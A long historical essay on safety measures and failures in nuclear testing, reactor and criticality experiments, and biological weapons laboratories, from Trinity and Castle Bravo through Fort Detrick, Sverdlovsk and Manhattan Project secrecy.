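Jumbo was not designed to contain a nuclear explosion. Trinity released the energy of about 21,000 tons of TNT, more than 8,000 times the load Jumbo had to bear. Bainbridge expected any yield above 500 tons to vaporise it. A yield of 100 to 300 tons would have been worse for the people nearby, because it would have broken the vessel into fragments. The doctors' safety plan allowed for the possibility that pieces weighing a few hundred pounds might fly almost as far as the shelters 10,000 yards away. Jumbo would therefore have limited the loss if the test failed completely, but added to the danger if it partly succeeded.

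Enclosing the explosion in Jumbo would also have spoiled most of the measurements. By March 1945 the test staff could no longer plan for both an enclosed and an open explosion, and they abandoned the plan to use the vessel. Hanford was by then producing more plutonium, and confidence in implosion had risen. The formal decision came only on 15 May, after Jumbo had left Ohio by rail. The crew stood it in a steel tower 800 yards from the bomb, and the Trinity explosion wrecked the tower but left Jumbo undamaged.

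Jumbo cost $12 million, about a sixth of what the project spent on Los Alamos. In April 1946 an Army lieutenant set off eight 500-pound bombs on its floor. The explosion blew off both ends and threw one piece, weighing more than 15 tons, 750 feet. Carlson was furious because he had designed the vessel for a charge hanging at its centre. Los Alamos still uses steel vessels, three to six feet across, to confine explosive experiments.

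### Trinity's fallout

The test staff rehearsed once, on 7 May 1945, by exploding 108 tons of conventional explosive threaded with tubes of dissolved reactor fuel. According to *The Trinity Test*, a draft history for the US public health agency CDC, smaller experiments had suggested that 10 percent of the radioactivity would stay within 300 feet. Only 2 percent stayed within 450 feet, and the rest went up with the smoke. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, doubted that much of it would ever reach the ground. About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that he expected nobody outside the controlled area to receive a measurable dose.

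Joseph Hirschfelder, a chemist at the laboratory, made a more worrying calculation that if dust rose to 10,000 feet and fell at a normal rate, towns 30 miles away might receive 7 roentgens an hour. The roentgen measures exposure to X-rays and gamma rays, and around 450 in a short time would kill about half the people exposed, without treatment. The safety plan described his assumptions as pessimistic but conceded that they could not be ruled out.

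The forecasters expected dry air, a cloud that would rise to between 20,000 and 25,000 feet, and a wind of at least 30 miles an hour that would carry it southeast, past the nearest towns. The planners based their calculations on a height of only 12,000 feet, because a lower cloud is more dangerous to people beneath it. The meteorologist assured the doctors that he could predict such conditions at least six days ahead. It rained on the night of the test. Groves wanted a result for President Truman, who was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, so he and Oppenheimer delayed the shot by only an hour and a half. The top of the cloud reached 45,000 to 55,000 feet and drifted northeast at 14 miles an hour.

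Precautions for the public were more elaborate than Oppenheimer's confidence suggests. Army intelligence agents tried to map every resident within 40 miles. A detachment of soldiers waited with vehicles to move people out, and the base camp had beds for 450. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) puts the detachment at 144 soldiers, while the CDC puts it at 160. Monitors in cars followed set routes and reported by telephone. Only Joseph Hoffman, the physicist who led them, had the authority to order an evacuation. Two days before the test, the doctors set the evacuation threshold at a peak of 15 roentgens an hour and the upper limit for total exposure over two weeks at 75 roentgens. An Energy Department worker today is allowed about 5 in a year.

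Nobody warned the residents. The Army had prepared two false press releases. One described an explosion at an ammunition dump, and the other, for use if people had to be evacuated, said the dump contained gas shells. The Army issued a version of the first, and newspapers reported the next day that explosives and pyrotechnics had gone off at the air base without hurting anyone. People downwind learned what had happened only after the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later.

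Little fallout landed within the first 10 to 15 miles of the tower, but a strip beyond that, about 100 miles long and 30 wide, had detectable contamination. Three hours after the explosion, a monitor in a canyon 20 miles to the northeast measured 20 roentgens an hour, which was above the evacuation threshold. Hoffman recorded 15 near the hamlet of Bingham. He ordered no evacuation because he believed the most contaminated places were uninhabited. But the intelligence agents had missed the Ratliffs, a couple living with their young grandson about a mile from the canyon.

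Two of the doctors found the Ratliffs the next day and decided to leave them where they were. Mr. Ratliff later said that the ground and fence posts had looked frosted for days. Hempelmann estimated the family's dose at 49.4 roentgens over six weeks. That was within the limit, but he and two colleagues noted that rain had probably washed radioactivity into the family's drinking water. The Ratliffs' dogs developed sores, and the government bought 75 damaged cattle from two nearby ranches.

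The monitoring failed in other ways too. The Albuquerque headquarters did not direct the teams as planned. The teams' instruments became contaminated, which distorted later readings, and one member of Hoffman's group told monitors at Bingham that they were wasting their time. Decades later Hempelmann said, "We were just damn lucky."

Later research has not produced a reliable estimate of the harm. The National Cancer Institute published six papers in 2020, drawing partly on film badges that the project had mailed to post offices across the state. Carr reports that the institute found both the doses and the number of resulting cancers too uncertain for any firm estimate. The uncertainty is partly due to secrecy. The monitors had concentrated on radiation in the open air, and nobody could ask families to keep track of what they ate and drank without telling them why.

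### Castle Bravo

Trinity's yield was several times Bainbridge's best guess of 4,000 tons, but he had planned safety precautions for up to 200,000 tons. The planners of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, left no such margin. They expected a yield of 5 or 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

Most of the error came from one assumption about the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, fuses very readily with deuterium. The Los Alamos designers treated the other 60 percent, lithium-7, as practically inert, so rechecking their calculation would not have revealed the error. But the neutrons that fusion releases are fast enough to break up lithium-7 too, yielding helium,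 tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium fed more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

The bomb exploded at the surface of a coral reef, so the fireball drew up a huge quantity of pulverised coral that came down as radioactive ash. Forecasts had become less favourable in the hours before the shot, but the commanders went ahead, and the wind carried the ash east over inhabited atolls. Nobody had moved the islanders or told them what the ash was. A medical team under the Navy doctor Eugene Cronkite made these estimates of what people received from gamma rays:

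| Atoll | People | Hours until fallout began | Hours until evacuation | Average dose (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 islanders | 4–6 | 50–51 | 175 |
| Ailinginae | 18 islanders | 4–6 | 58 | 69 |
| Rongerik | 28 American servicemen | 7 | 28–34 | 78 |
| Utirik | 157 islanders | 22 | 55–78 | 14 |

The Rongelap figure is about three and a half times what Hempelmann estimated for the Ratliffs, and the islanders received that dose in two days instead of six weeks. The American servicemen had instruments and left first. Many people from Rongelap suffered burns where ash had settled on their skin, and some lost their hair. Most of the islanders who were under ten at the time later developed thyroid nodules because they had swallowed radioactive iodine with their food and water. The figures in the table don't include exposure from swallowed iodine.

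The 23 crew members of the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon No. 5* were working outside the danger zone that the United States had announced. Later estimates of their doses range from about 170 to 600 roentgens. They sailed home without telling anyone by radio, and the US government could keep the scale of the accident quiet until they reached port. Their radio operator died that September. In February 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, acknowledged that about 7,000 square miles, nearly the land area of New Jersey, had been so dangerous that survival depended on leaving or taking shelter.

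### Burying the explosion

By 1956 public anger over fallout had led the weapons laboratories to look for ways to reduce it. They could make test bombs smaller, get less of the bombs' energy from fission, or explode them underground. Only underground testing offered any hope of eliminating fallout, according to *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions.

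The first American attempt to contain a nuclear test underground, in July 1957, used an open shaft 499 feet deep. Radioactive gas shot out of the top, but about 90 percent of the fission products stayed underground. Two months later, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test was completely contained. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground and prohibited any explosion that sent radioactive debris across the testing country's borders.

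For more than a decade the testers had no good theory of why the method worked, and some joked about a "mystical magical membrane". They eventually concluded that the bomb vaporises the surrounding rock and pushes out a cavity full of steam. The rock beyond is compressed and then springs back, pressing together around the cavity, much like the stones of an arch, so tightly that the gas cannot force cracks through it. Pores in the rock absorb any gas that leaks out. When the cavity cools and its roof falls in, the cold rubble condenses the steam, which removes most of the pressure. This also works in loose sediment, but clay full of water is too weak to stay tightly compressed around the cavity.

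The main choice was how deep to put the bomb. By 1989 the general rule was

depth in feet = 400 × ∛(yield in kilotons)

A test of 150 kilotons, the limit the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974, needed a depth of about 2,125 feet, which is 400 feet times the cube root of 150. The rule uses a cube root because the volume of the cavity grows in proportion to the energy released, so its radius grows as the cube root. The Office of Technology Assessment gives that radius as 55 feet times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. A bomb of any size was therefore buried about seven cavity radii deep, and a bomb eight times as powerful needed only twice the depth.

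The coefficient of 400 came from experience. The first version of the rule used 300, which would put a 150-kiloton bomb at about 1,600 feet. In October 1958, testers buried the bomb for a test called Blanca at exactly the scaled depth of 300 feet, and the explosion broke through to the surface. They began adding a few hundred feet for safety. Later they also set a minimum depth of 600 feet, because seeps in their records were about half as likely below that depth as above 500 feet, even at the same scaled depth.

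A second safeguard addressed the risk of a larger yield than expected, as had happened at Bravo. Engineers calculated the burial depth from the largest yield they thought the device could physically produce, which was often much larger than the yield they expected. The device would therefore be deep enough even if its yield reached the top of the designers' range, but this would not protect them from a reaction nobody had thought of.

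The shaft was the easiest way out for the gas, so crews filled it after lowering the bomb. Los Alamos repeated a pattern of 50 feet of gravel, 10 feet of sand and a plug, while its rival laboratory at Livermore typically used six plugs of gypsum concrete. The plugs forced gas sideways into the porous rock and kept the filling from dropping out if the ground below collapsed. Between 50 and 250 instrument cables also ran down the shaft. Workers blocked each one to keep gas from travelling through it, and spread the bundles apart at the plugs so that grout could seal the gaps between the cables.

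Tests in horizontal tunnels were harder to contain, because radiation had to travel down a pipe to the experimenters' equipment and the pipe then had to be shut before the debris arrived. In a typical design, gas-driven doors a foot thick closed within 0.03 seconds, and a falling door of up to nine tons closed within 0.75 seconds. Two more sets of plugs stood behind them. Each of the three nested spaces was meant to contain the explosion if the others failed.

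### Baneberry and what changed afterwards

On 18 December 1970 a 10-kiloton test called Baneberry burst through the Nevada desert and sent up a cloud that monitors tracked as far as the Canadian border. It contaminated 86 workers at the site. The bomb was buried about 900 feet down, and the later depth rule would have required only about 860, so shallow burial was not the problem.

Investigators first blamed steam from undetected groundwater. Later analysis pointed to the geology. Waterlogged clay near the bomb was too weak to form a tight shell, a buried face of hard rock reflected the shock back and strengthened it, and a nearby fault gave the gas a path upwards. The Office of Technology Assessment still called the exact cause a mystery in 1989.

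The Atomic Energy Commission stopped testing for seven months and rewrote its procedures. The US Geological Survey now checked each proposed shaft for faults, hard basement rock, clay, and carbonate rock, which releases carbon dioxide when heated that can push radioactive gas upwards. About one in 25 proved unsuitable for its test. A Containment Evaluation Panel, which first met in March 1971, then examined the whole design. Its members came from the weapons laboratories, the Geological Survey and a Nevada research institute, and several were outside specialists.

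Panel members gave separate judgements instead of voting: A for high confidence, B for less but adequate confidence, and C for some doubt. The rules forbade them to consider cost, schedule or the purpose of the test. The panel could only advise the official in charge of the Nevada site, but its opinions went into the permanent file for each request to detonate. As of 1989, no request with even one C had gone forward. The panel resembled the separate group of checkers that Ord thought Los Alamos should have had in 1945, although most of the institutions on it took part in the testing programme.

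The releases fell enormously:

| Source | Radioactivity released (curies) |
|---|---|
| Nevada atmospheric tests, 1951–63 | 12,000,000,000 |
| Major releases from underground tests, 1958–70 | 25,300,000 |
| – of which Baneberry | 6,700,000 |
| All releases from underground tests, 1971–88 | 54,000 |
| – of which containment failures and late seeps | 11,500 |

The Baneberry test alone released more than 120 times as much radioactivity as all the tests of the next 18 years combined. Someone standing at the most exposed point on the site boundary for every one of those later tests would have received a total dose equivalent to 32 extra minutes of natural background radiation.

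The reforms after Baneberry probably explain only part of the improvement. Three tests in 1962 account for 14.8 million of the 25.3 million curies, and the United States was then still testing in the open air and had little reason to worry about leaks. Apart from those three and Baneberry, the 26 major releases before 1971 averaged about 146,000 curies each. That average is still nearly three times the total for the later period, so the improvement was large even on this stricter comparison.

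The panel's grades were less useful as predictions. Four of more than 200 tests failed its standard, which required that no radioactivity be detectable off the site and that none escape unexpectedly on it. All four had received good grades beforehand. Riola, in 1980, had eight As, but it exploded with only a small fraction of its expected yield, and a plug failed. Weak explosions are harder to contain in a shaft because they are less likely to squeeze the rock into a tight shell, so a safety margin based on the largest possible yield gave no protection. Before Diagonal Line, in 1971, members did foresee a late gas leak but thought it would be too weak to detect off the site. Officials decided the test was worth the risk, and monitors detected the gas beyond the boundary.

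The count of four containment failures also excludes deliberate releases, such as the one that followed the Mighty Oak tunnel test of 1986. In that test, radioactive material broke through two of the three nested barriers and destroyed $32 million of equipment. Over the following weeks, crews vented 36,000 curies so that they could get back into the tunnel. That was two-thirds of all the radioactivity released since Baneberry.

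The panel gave nine As to Midas Myth, a tunnel test in February 1984, and the test kept all its radioactive material inside the innermost barrier. But three hours after the explosion, the ground above collapsed into a crater and injured several people, one of whom later died of complications. Shaft tests of the same yield and depth had sometimes produced craters, but no tunnel test ever had, so nobody had analysed the possibility.

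## Working with critical assemblies and pathogens in the laboratory

Laboratory workers handled metal that was almost critical, or bacteria they could inhale in a single breath, from within arm's reach, while bomb testers could keep miles of desert or hundreds of feet of rock between themselves and an explosion.

### Chicago Pile-1

Chicago Pile-1, the reactor that Fermi's team built under the university stadium, was a stack of about 45,000 graphite blocks holding some 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. It had no radiation shielding or cooling system, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. Graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so rods covered in cadmium kept k, the number of new fissions each fission causes, below 1 until somebody pulled them out.

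A reactor can be controlled because a small fraction of its neutrons are delayed. Most leave the nucleus the instant it splits, but about 0.65 percent come from the fragments seconds or even minutes later. As long as k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is below about 1.0065, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so it grows slowly. Above that threshold, which physicists call prompt criticality, the immediate neutrons can make the reaction grow by themselves, and the power can rise faster than anyone can react.

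*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning about advanced AI, puts the pile's neutron multiplication factor, k, at 1.0006 on 2 December 1942, about a tenth of the way from criticality to prompt criticality. The power doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000 times but reaching only half a watt. Another 40 minutes at that rate would have taken it to about half a megawatt, unless the heat had slowed the reaction first.

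Fermi approached this point in small steps. His team had already built 30 piles too small to sustain a reaction, and he used measurements taken as the new pile grew to predict, almost to the brick, when it would become critical. On the day of the experiment, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the physicist George Weil drew out the last control rod, usually by a foot or less at a time. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, which meant k was still below 1. Fermi compared the level with his prediction before he gave the next order.

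The team had also prepared in case Fermi was wrong. An automatic rod would go in if the neutron count passed a set limit. Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut a rope, so that a weight would pull in an emergency rod. Three men on a platform were ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. The automatic rod slammed in before noon because somebody had set its limit too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

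Nobody outside the project had a say in the experiment. Compton allowed it to go ahead in Chicago because builders had fallen behind on a site outside the city and Fermi had convinced him by calculation that a runaway reaction was out of the question. Compton did not ask Robert Hutchins, the university's president, because he thought Hutchins would have had to refuse. Whether Hutchins knew anyway is still disputed, according to UChicago News. Nobody notified the mayor. The Atomic Energy Commission's official historians later described it as "a possibly catastrophic experiment" in a crowded city.

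The If Anyone Builds It site argues that Fermi's understanding of the reaction kept Chicago safe, and that visible precautions had little to do with it. This understates the value of the axe and the cadmium solution, which were there in case that understanding failed. But they could only have stopped a reaction that was growing slowly. The site concedes that an unknown effect might have raised k, the neutron multiplication factor, too fast for anyone to respond, much as an overlooked reaction in lithium tripled the yield of Castle Bravo.

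### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Louis Slotin, who was among the 43 people present in Chicago that day, later worked at Los Alamos with experimenters who measured how close a piece of metal was to critical. They surrounded the metal with a material that reflects neutrons and watched the neutron count rise as they added more of the material. They did this by hand, although a prompt-critical burst in solid plutonium is over before anyone can move.

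APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) describes an early warning. The physicist Robert Wilson was present at an experiment with a stack of cubes when someone switched a counter back on and it lit up immediately. He believed a few more cubes could have made the stack lethal. Wilson complained angrily to Oppenheimer but had to leave for Trinity the next day and let the matter drop. He later said, "I might have saved the lives of two people."

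On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone late at night, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core. As he held the last brick over the top, his counters showed that it would make the assembly supercritical. He pulled back his hand and dropped the brick onto the core. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice*, he exposed himself to more radiation when he took the assembly apart.

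The burst released about enough energy to boil a litre of water, but Daghlian received roughly 510 rem and died 25 days later. An Army guard in the building received about 50 rem. (The rem measures biological dose, and one roentgen of gamma rays delivers about one rem.)

On 21 May 1946 Slotin used the same core to demonstrate a similar experiment with two half-shells of beryllium. The upper shell had to be kept from closing over the core, and Slotin was holding it open with the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. He received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

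Daghlian had no partner to check his work, and Slotin's procedure depended entirely on a steady hand. Neither experiment had a mechanical stop. Gravity pulled the brick and the shell at Los Alamos in the dangerous direction, whereas the emergency rod in Chicago had a weight that would have pulled it to safety.

Slotin's death ended experiments by hand at Los Alamos. Operators moved a quarter of a mile away from the assemblies, and other American sites built shielded cells. Accidents continued, but *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) records that each "disaster" was harmless at this distance. In February 1951 two pieces of uranium in a water tank produced a burst ten times as large as Daghlian's, and nobody received a dose. In April 1952 the team assembled too much uranium because two people had independently made the same error in a calculation,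 but the distance protected the operators. Elsewhere, experiments with uranium metal killed two people at a Soviet weapons laboratory in 1968 and one at another Russian laboratory in 1997.

Chemical plants also had criticality accidents, because a solution of plutonium or uranium can become critical if it collects in a vessel of the wrong shape. McLaughlin and colleagues list 22 such accidents up to 1999. None happened in storage, although staff at Oak Ridge had worried about storage during the war. Each accident had several causes, and equipment failure was never an important one.

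In December 1968, workers at the Soviet Mayak plutonium plant broke the rules by pouring a plutonium solution into a 60-litre vessel, where it went critical. Their supervisor tricked the radiation officer into leaving, went back in alone and set off a larger burst of radiation that killed him. The review blames one fatal accident, apparently this one, on a supervisor's anxiety to put things right before management found out. It recommends rules that encourage people to report their own mistakes.

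### Infections at Fort Detrick

A counter detects a burst of neutrons at once, but someone who breathes in bacteria may feel nothing for weeks and then mistake the illness for flu. This made infections hard to count at the biological weapons laboratories that the Army opened in 1943 at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Frederick, Maryland. Staff there grew the germs that cause anthrax, brucellosis, tularemia and other diseases, at first mostly on open benches.

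*Pandora's Gamble* (Young, 2023) cites an Army estimate that 13 to 48 percent of the laboratory workers became infected, depending on the organism. By the end of 1950 there had been more than 145 confirmed infections. Sherwood Davis, who washed the glassware, was one of the patients.

Arnold Wedum, a doctor and bacteriologist, took charge of safety in 1946 and set out to learn how each person had fallen ill. The National Research Council's *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research* (2011) reports that staff in his programme treated every infection as laboratory-acquired until proven otherwise, that annual blood tests revealed infections without symptoms, and that nobody was disciplined for reporting an exposure.

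In *Safety Program at Camp Detrick, 1944 to 1953*, Wedum (1953) warned that supervisors varied greatly in how conscientiously they reported accidents. The total of 340 accidents, exposing 604 people, is therefore probably too low.

Some remedies were simple. Workers had been sucking liquids into glass tubes by mouth, and making mechanical pipettes compulsory almost eliminated the accidents this caused. Long sleeves and taped gloves helped cut cases of skin anthrax from 23 in 1944 and 1945 to two between 1948 and 1952.

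The engineers built ventilated cabinets for more dangerous work. The simplest, Class I, has an open front and draws air inwards, away from the worker. A Class III cabinet is completely closed, and the worker reaches in through attached rubber gloves. Staff exposed animals to airborne germs in chambers that stood in rooms with lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air would leak into the rooms and not out.

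The outgoing air also needed cleaning. Electrostatic filters rated at 85 percent efficiency achieved only 65 to 78 percent in tests, and maintenance crews had no time to give the filters the monthly cleaning they needed. In the buildings with the more infectious germs, engineers added two layers of spun glass behind these filters, which stopped 99 percent of test bacteria. A newer glass-fibre paper let through only about two bacteria in 100 million. Incinerators heated the most contaminated air to nearly 300°C. Staff checked for leaks by spraying harmless bacteria inside the chambers and taking samples outside.

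A closed cabinet was weakest where objects left it. Workers passed them out through a bath of disinfectant, but no disinfectant killed anthrax spores in a reasonable time.

Infections that put people in hospital, excluding 14 cases caused by a vaccine, rose from a total of 10 in 1947 and 1948 to 28 in 1951, then fell to 22 in 1952. Wedum attributed the rise to the growing amount of work and the fall to the cabinets, which became common in 1951. His best evidence was a well-equipped building whose staff handled brucellosis bacteria throughout 1952 without a case, which had never happened before at the camp. Infections occurred "with monotonous regularity" in three buildings with little or no such equipment. The comparison is imperfect because staff in those buildings worked with other organisms.

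The remaining cabinets were late because the engineering division was short of staff. Wedum had to choose between stopping the work and allowing illnesses he knew how to prevent. He tolerated some existing operations but refused new ones without proper equipment.

By mid-1953 one worker had died, of inhaled anthrax in 1951. The wives of two employees had also caught diseases being studied in their husbands' laboratories, and one of the husbands had never been ill.

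Wedum thought that infections might soon fall "to the vanishing point", which proved too hopeful. Rusnak, Kortepeter and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of occupationally acquired illnesses from biological threat agents*, reviewed the records up to 1969. They found that protective measures and training prevented most infections with anthrax, glanders and plague, but failed against germs that cause disease in very small doses. About ten tularemia bacteria can make a person ill, whereas the median infective dose of anthrax is thought to be 8,000 to 10,000 spores. If a worker inhales 100 organisms from a small leak, that is ten times enough for tularemia and only about 1 percent of the anthrax dose. Against the more infectious diseases, the large improvement came with vaccines:

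| Disease | Infections a year with cabinets but no effective vaccine | Infections a year after vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Tularemia | 15 | 1 |
| Q fever | 3.4 | 0 |
| Venezuelan equine encephalitis | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Doctors diagnosed 452 infections over the whole weapons programme, from 1943 to 1969, or about 16 a year. The Army institute that has worked on biological defence at Fort Detrick since then had five from 1989 to 2002, according to USAMRIID's *Managing Occupational Exposures to Potential Bioterrorist Agents* (2004). Defensive research uses concentrated germs less often, so better containment explains only part of the difference.

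### Sverdlovsk

In spring 1979, a missing filter caused an anthrax epidemic in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where a military plant was processing anthrax for use in weapons. Someone had removed a clogged filter from the exhaust vent and nobody replaced it, and the machines ran as usual for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the accident to a miscommunication about a filter that was out for cleaning.

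The release may have been as little as several milligrams of spores. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* reports 77 confirmed cases of inhalational anthrax and 68 deaths in 43 days. Soviet documents recorded 64 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105. The true death toll is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Guillemin writes in *Anthrax* that they traced it to the black market. American agencies suspected an accident at the plant. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first favoured the Soviet explanation and spent years asking Moscow to let him investigate. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, said the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. Meselson's team reached the city that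 year, interviewed doctors and bereaved families, visited cemeteries and collected documents that officials had failed to confiscate.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, relied mainly on mapping where the victims had lived and worked. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military plant to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line, which was parallel to the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, so it could not explain why the cases lined up with the wind. The general in charge of Russia's biological defence still doubted that the plant was responsible.

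### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and politicians. The letters infected 22 people and killed five (Medical Xpress, 2016). The FBI used genetic analysis to trace the spores and in 2008 blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick.

The evidence does not make it certain that an employee of the Army institute sent the letters, although *The Biosafety Research Road Map* states this as fact. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case against him. In 2011 a scientific panel concluded that the genetic evidence could not by itself establish where the spores came from. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist who had worked at the institute, and the government later cleared him and paid him a settlement.

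If the FBI was right about Ivins, the cabinets and filters worked, but an insider carried the spores past them. Screening staff might have stopped him. An inventory probably would not have, because a thief can take a trace of a culture too small to be missed and grow the rest.

### How the failures came to light

| Failure | First evidence | Who had it | Time until the cause was known |
|---|---|---|---|
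| Los Alamos criticality accidents | Neutron burst | People in the room | Seconds |
| Fort Detrick infections | Fever or a blood test | Patients and Army doctors | Often weeks; some causes never found |
| Sverdlovsk | Hospitals filling with patients | Local doctors and families | 13 years for the public |
| Anthrax letters | Patients and contaminated post | Doctors, then the public | Seven years to an official finding, still in dispute |

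How quickly people discovered a problem depended partly on the hazard and partly on who controlled the evidence. The people of Sverdlovsk knew about the deaths, but the Soviet government was able to hide the missing filter. Fort Detrick kept good records but shared them with few people. Its doctors described some cases in medical journals, but Wedum's full report stayed secret until December 1979, eight months after the Sverdlovsk outbreak began.

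## Dividing knowledge inside a secret programme

Fort Detrick's managers kept their infection records from outsiders. Groves went further and kept much of the Manhattan Project's information from its own workers, so that any one spy or talkative employee could reveal little. The drawback of compartmentalization is that people may not know they need information they haven't been given.

In March 1942, Roosevelt sent Vannevar Bush a short note that authorised the Army-led effort to build bombs and required "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to treat this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Wellerstein's book, points out that the American state had almost no system for keeping secrets before the 1940s and made one up as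 it went along.

### Groves's rules

Workers on the Manhattan Project could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without permission, according to the Nuclear Museum, the US national museum of nuclear history. Henry Smyth, a physicist, joked that because he ran two of the project's divisions, the rules did not allow him to talk to himself (Wellerstein, 2013, *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*).

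The Army chose an isolated site for the design laboratory because universities, where most fission research had taken place, were too hard to seal off. New arrivals had trouble finding it. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how the physicist Nicholas Metropolis followed cryptic instructions to an unmarked office in Santa Fe, where someone sent him on to a second address. At Los Alamos, a fence nine and a half feet high surrounded the technical area, and a second enclosed the whole town. Badge colours showed which areas the wearer could enter. Prominent scientists travelled under false names, and Oppenheimer used the name James Oberhelm.

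From December 1943 censors read all personal mail. Los Alamos residents left their outgoing letters unsealed, and the censors either sealed them or sent them back with a note of the rule they had broken. They returned one letter from the physicist Richard Feynman because it contained the decimal expansion of 1/273, which looked like a code. The rules allowed residents to complain about how the Army ran the place, and Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that he got a letter through giving the size and position of a hole workmen had cut in the fence.

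Other rules were also looser in practice than on paper. Officially, residents could leave the area only in emergencies until autumn 1944, and even then could not visit Santa Fe or Albuquerque. Yet in March 1944 the post's commander wrote that many of his people went into town for shopping and weekends. Scientists often forgot to lock up their papers, and night patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week. Feynman found he could pull papers out through a gap in the bottom of the padlocked filing cabinets.

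### What Oppenheimer won at Los Alamos

Groves first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory, with the scientists serving as officers. Oppenheimer did not much mind, but many of the people he was trying to recruit objected, so Groves gave way while reserving the right to try again later. Oppenheimer cared more about free discussion inside the laboratory, and in return for it he accepted tight controls on contact with the outside world.

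In June 1943 Oppenheimer set out the laboratory's internal rules. Anyone could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. He did not regulate talk, although he urged everyone to think before speaking. Group leaders could release particular pieces of information, and division leaders could give any cleared person general access with a written recommendation. The laboratory also began a colloquium, which soon became weekly, where scientists discussed the bomb as a whole.

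Groves complained that the colloquium involved too much discussion of the overall project. Anyone who attended could give away far more than someone who knew about only one component. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale and that such exchanges were essential for solving difficult problems. They compromised by admitting the scientific staff and excluding technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and the project's Chicago laboratory, even though Los Alamos needed that information for its work.

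Each of them had a point. Two scientists at Los Alamos were passing information to the Soviet Union, as Groves might have feared, but a need-to-know rule could not have kept implosion secret from people who worked on it. The openness probably helped the laboratory in July 1944, when it dropped the plutonium gun and had to reassign people quickly to implosion, a problem many of them already understood.

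*Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) offers a reason for the difference in outlook. Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many components of the project, and most of the others were construction and manufacturing. A pipefitter at Oak Ridge could do good work without knowing what a critical mass was, but problems arose when the plant's chemists did not know either.

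### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The chemists at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, asked to see what they were doing. The Army at first refused, because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè did visit, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. They told him they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and had not considered that it might explode until he asked.

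The Army officers knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of uranium-235 and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material at once. They did not know that water slows neutrons, as the graphite did in Fermi's reactor, and that slower neutrons can sustain a chain reaction in far less uranium. In water, as little as 350 grams of uranium enriched to 50 percent could be dangerous. According to Feynman, the officers' first reaction was that nobody should have told the plant anything, because now everyone was upset.

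Oppenheimer asked Segrè to note every place in the plant where uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely come together. Robert Christy's group worked on solutions and Feynman's on dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to deliver the results, but he caught pneumonia in April 1944 and Feynman went instead. Feynman found more hazards than Segrè had. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed another on the other side of the wall, close enough for neutrons to pass between them. The simple remedies were to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and to space the boxes farther apart.

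A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff the safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that people could not obey rules they did not understand. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if he met resistance, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its conditions were met. Feynman told the colonel this and said the condition was that the staff be fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

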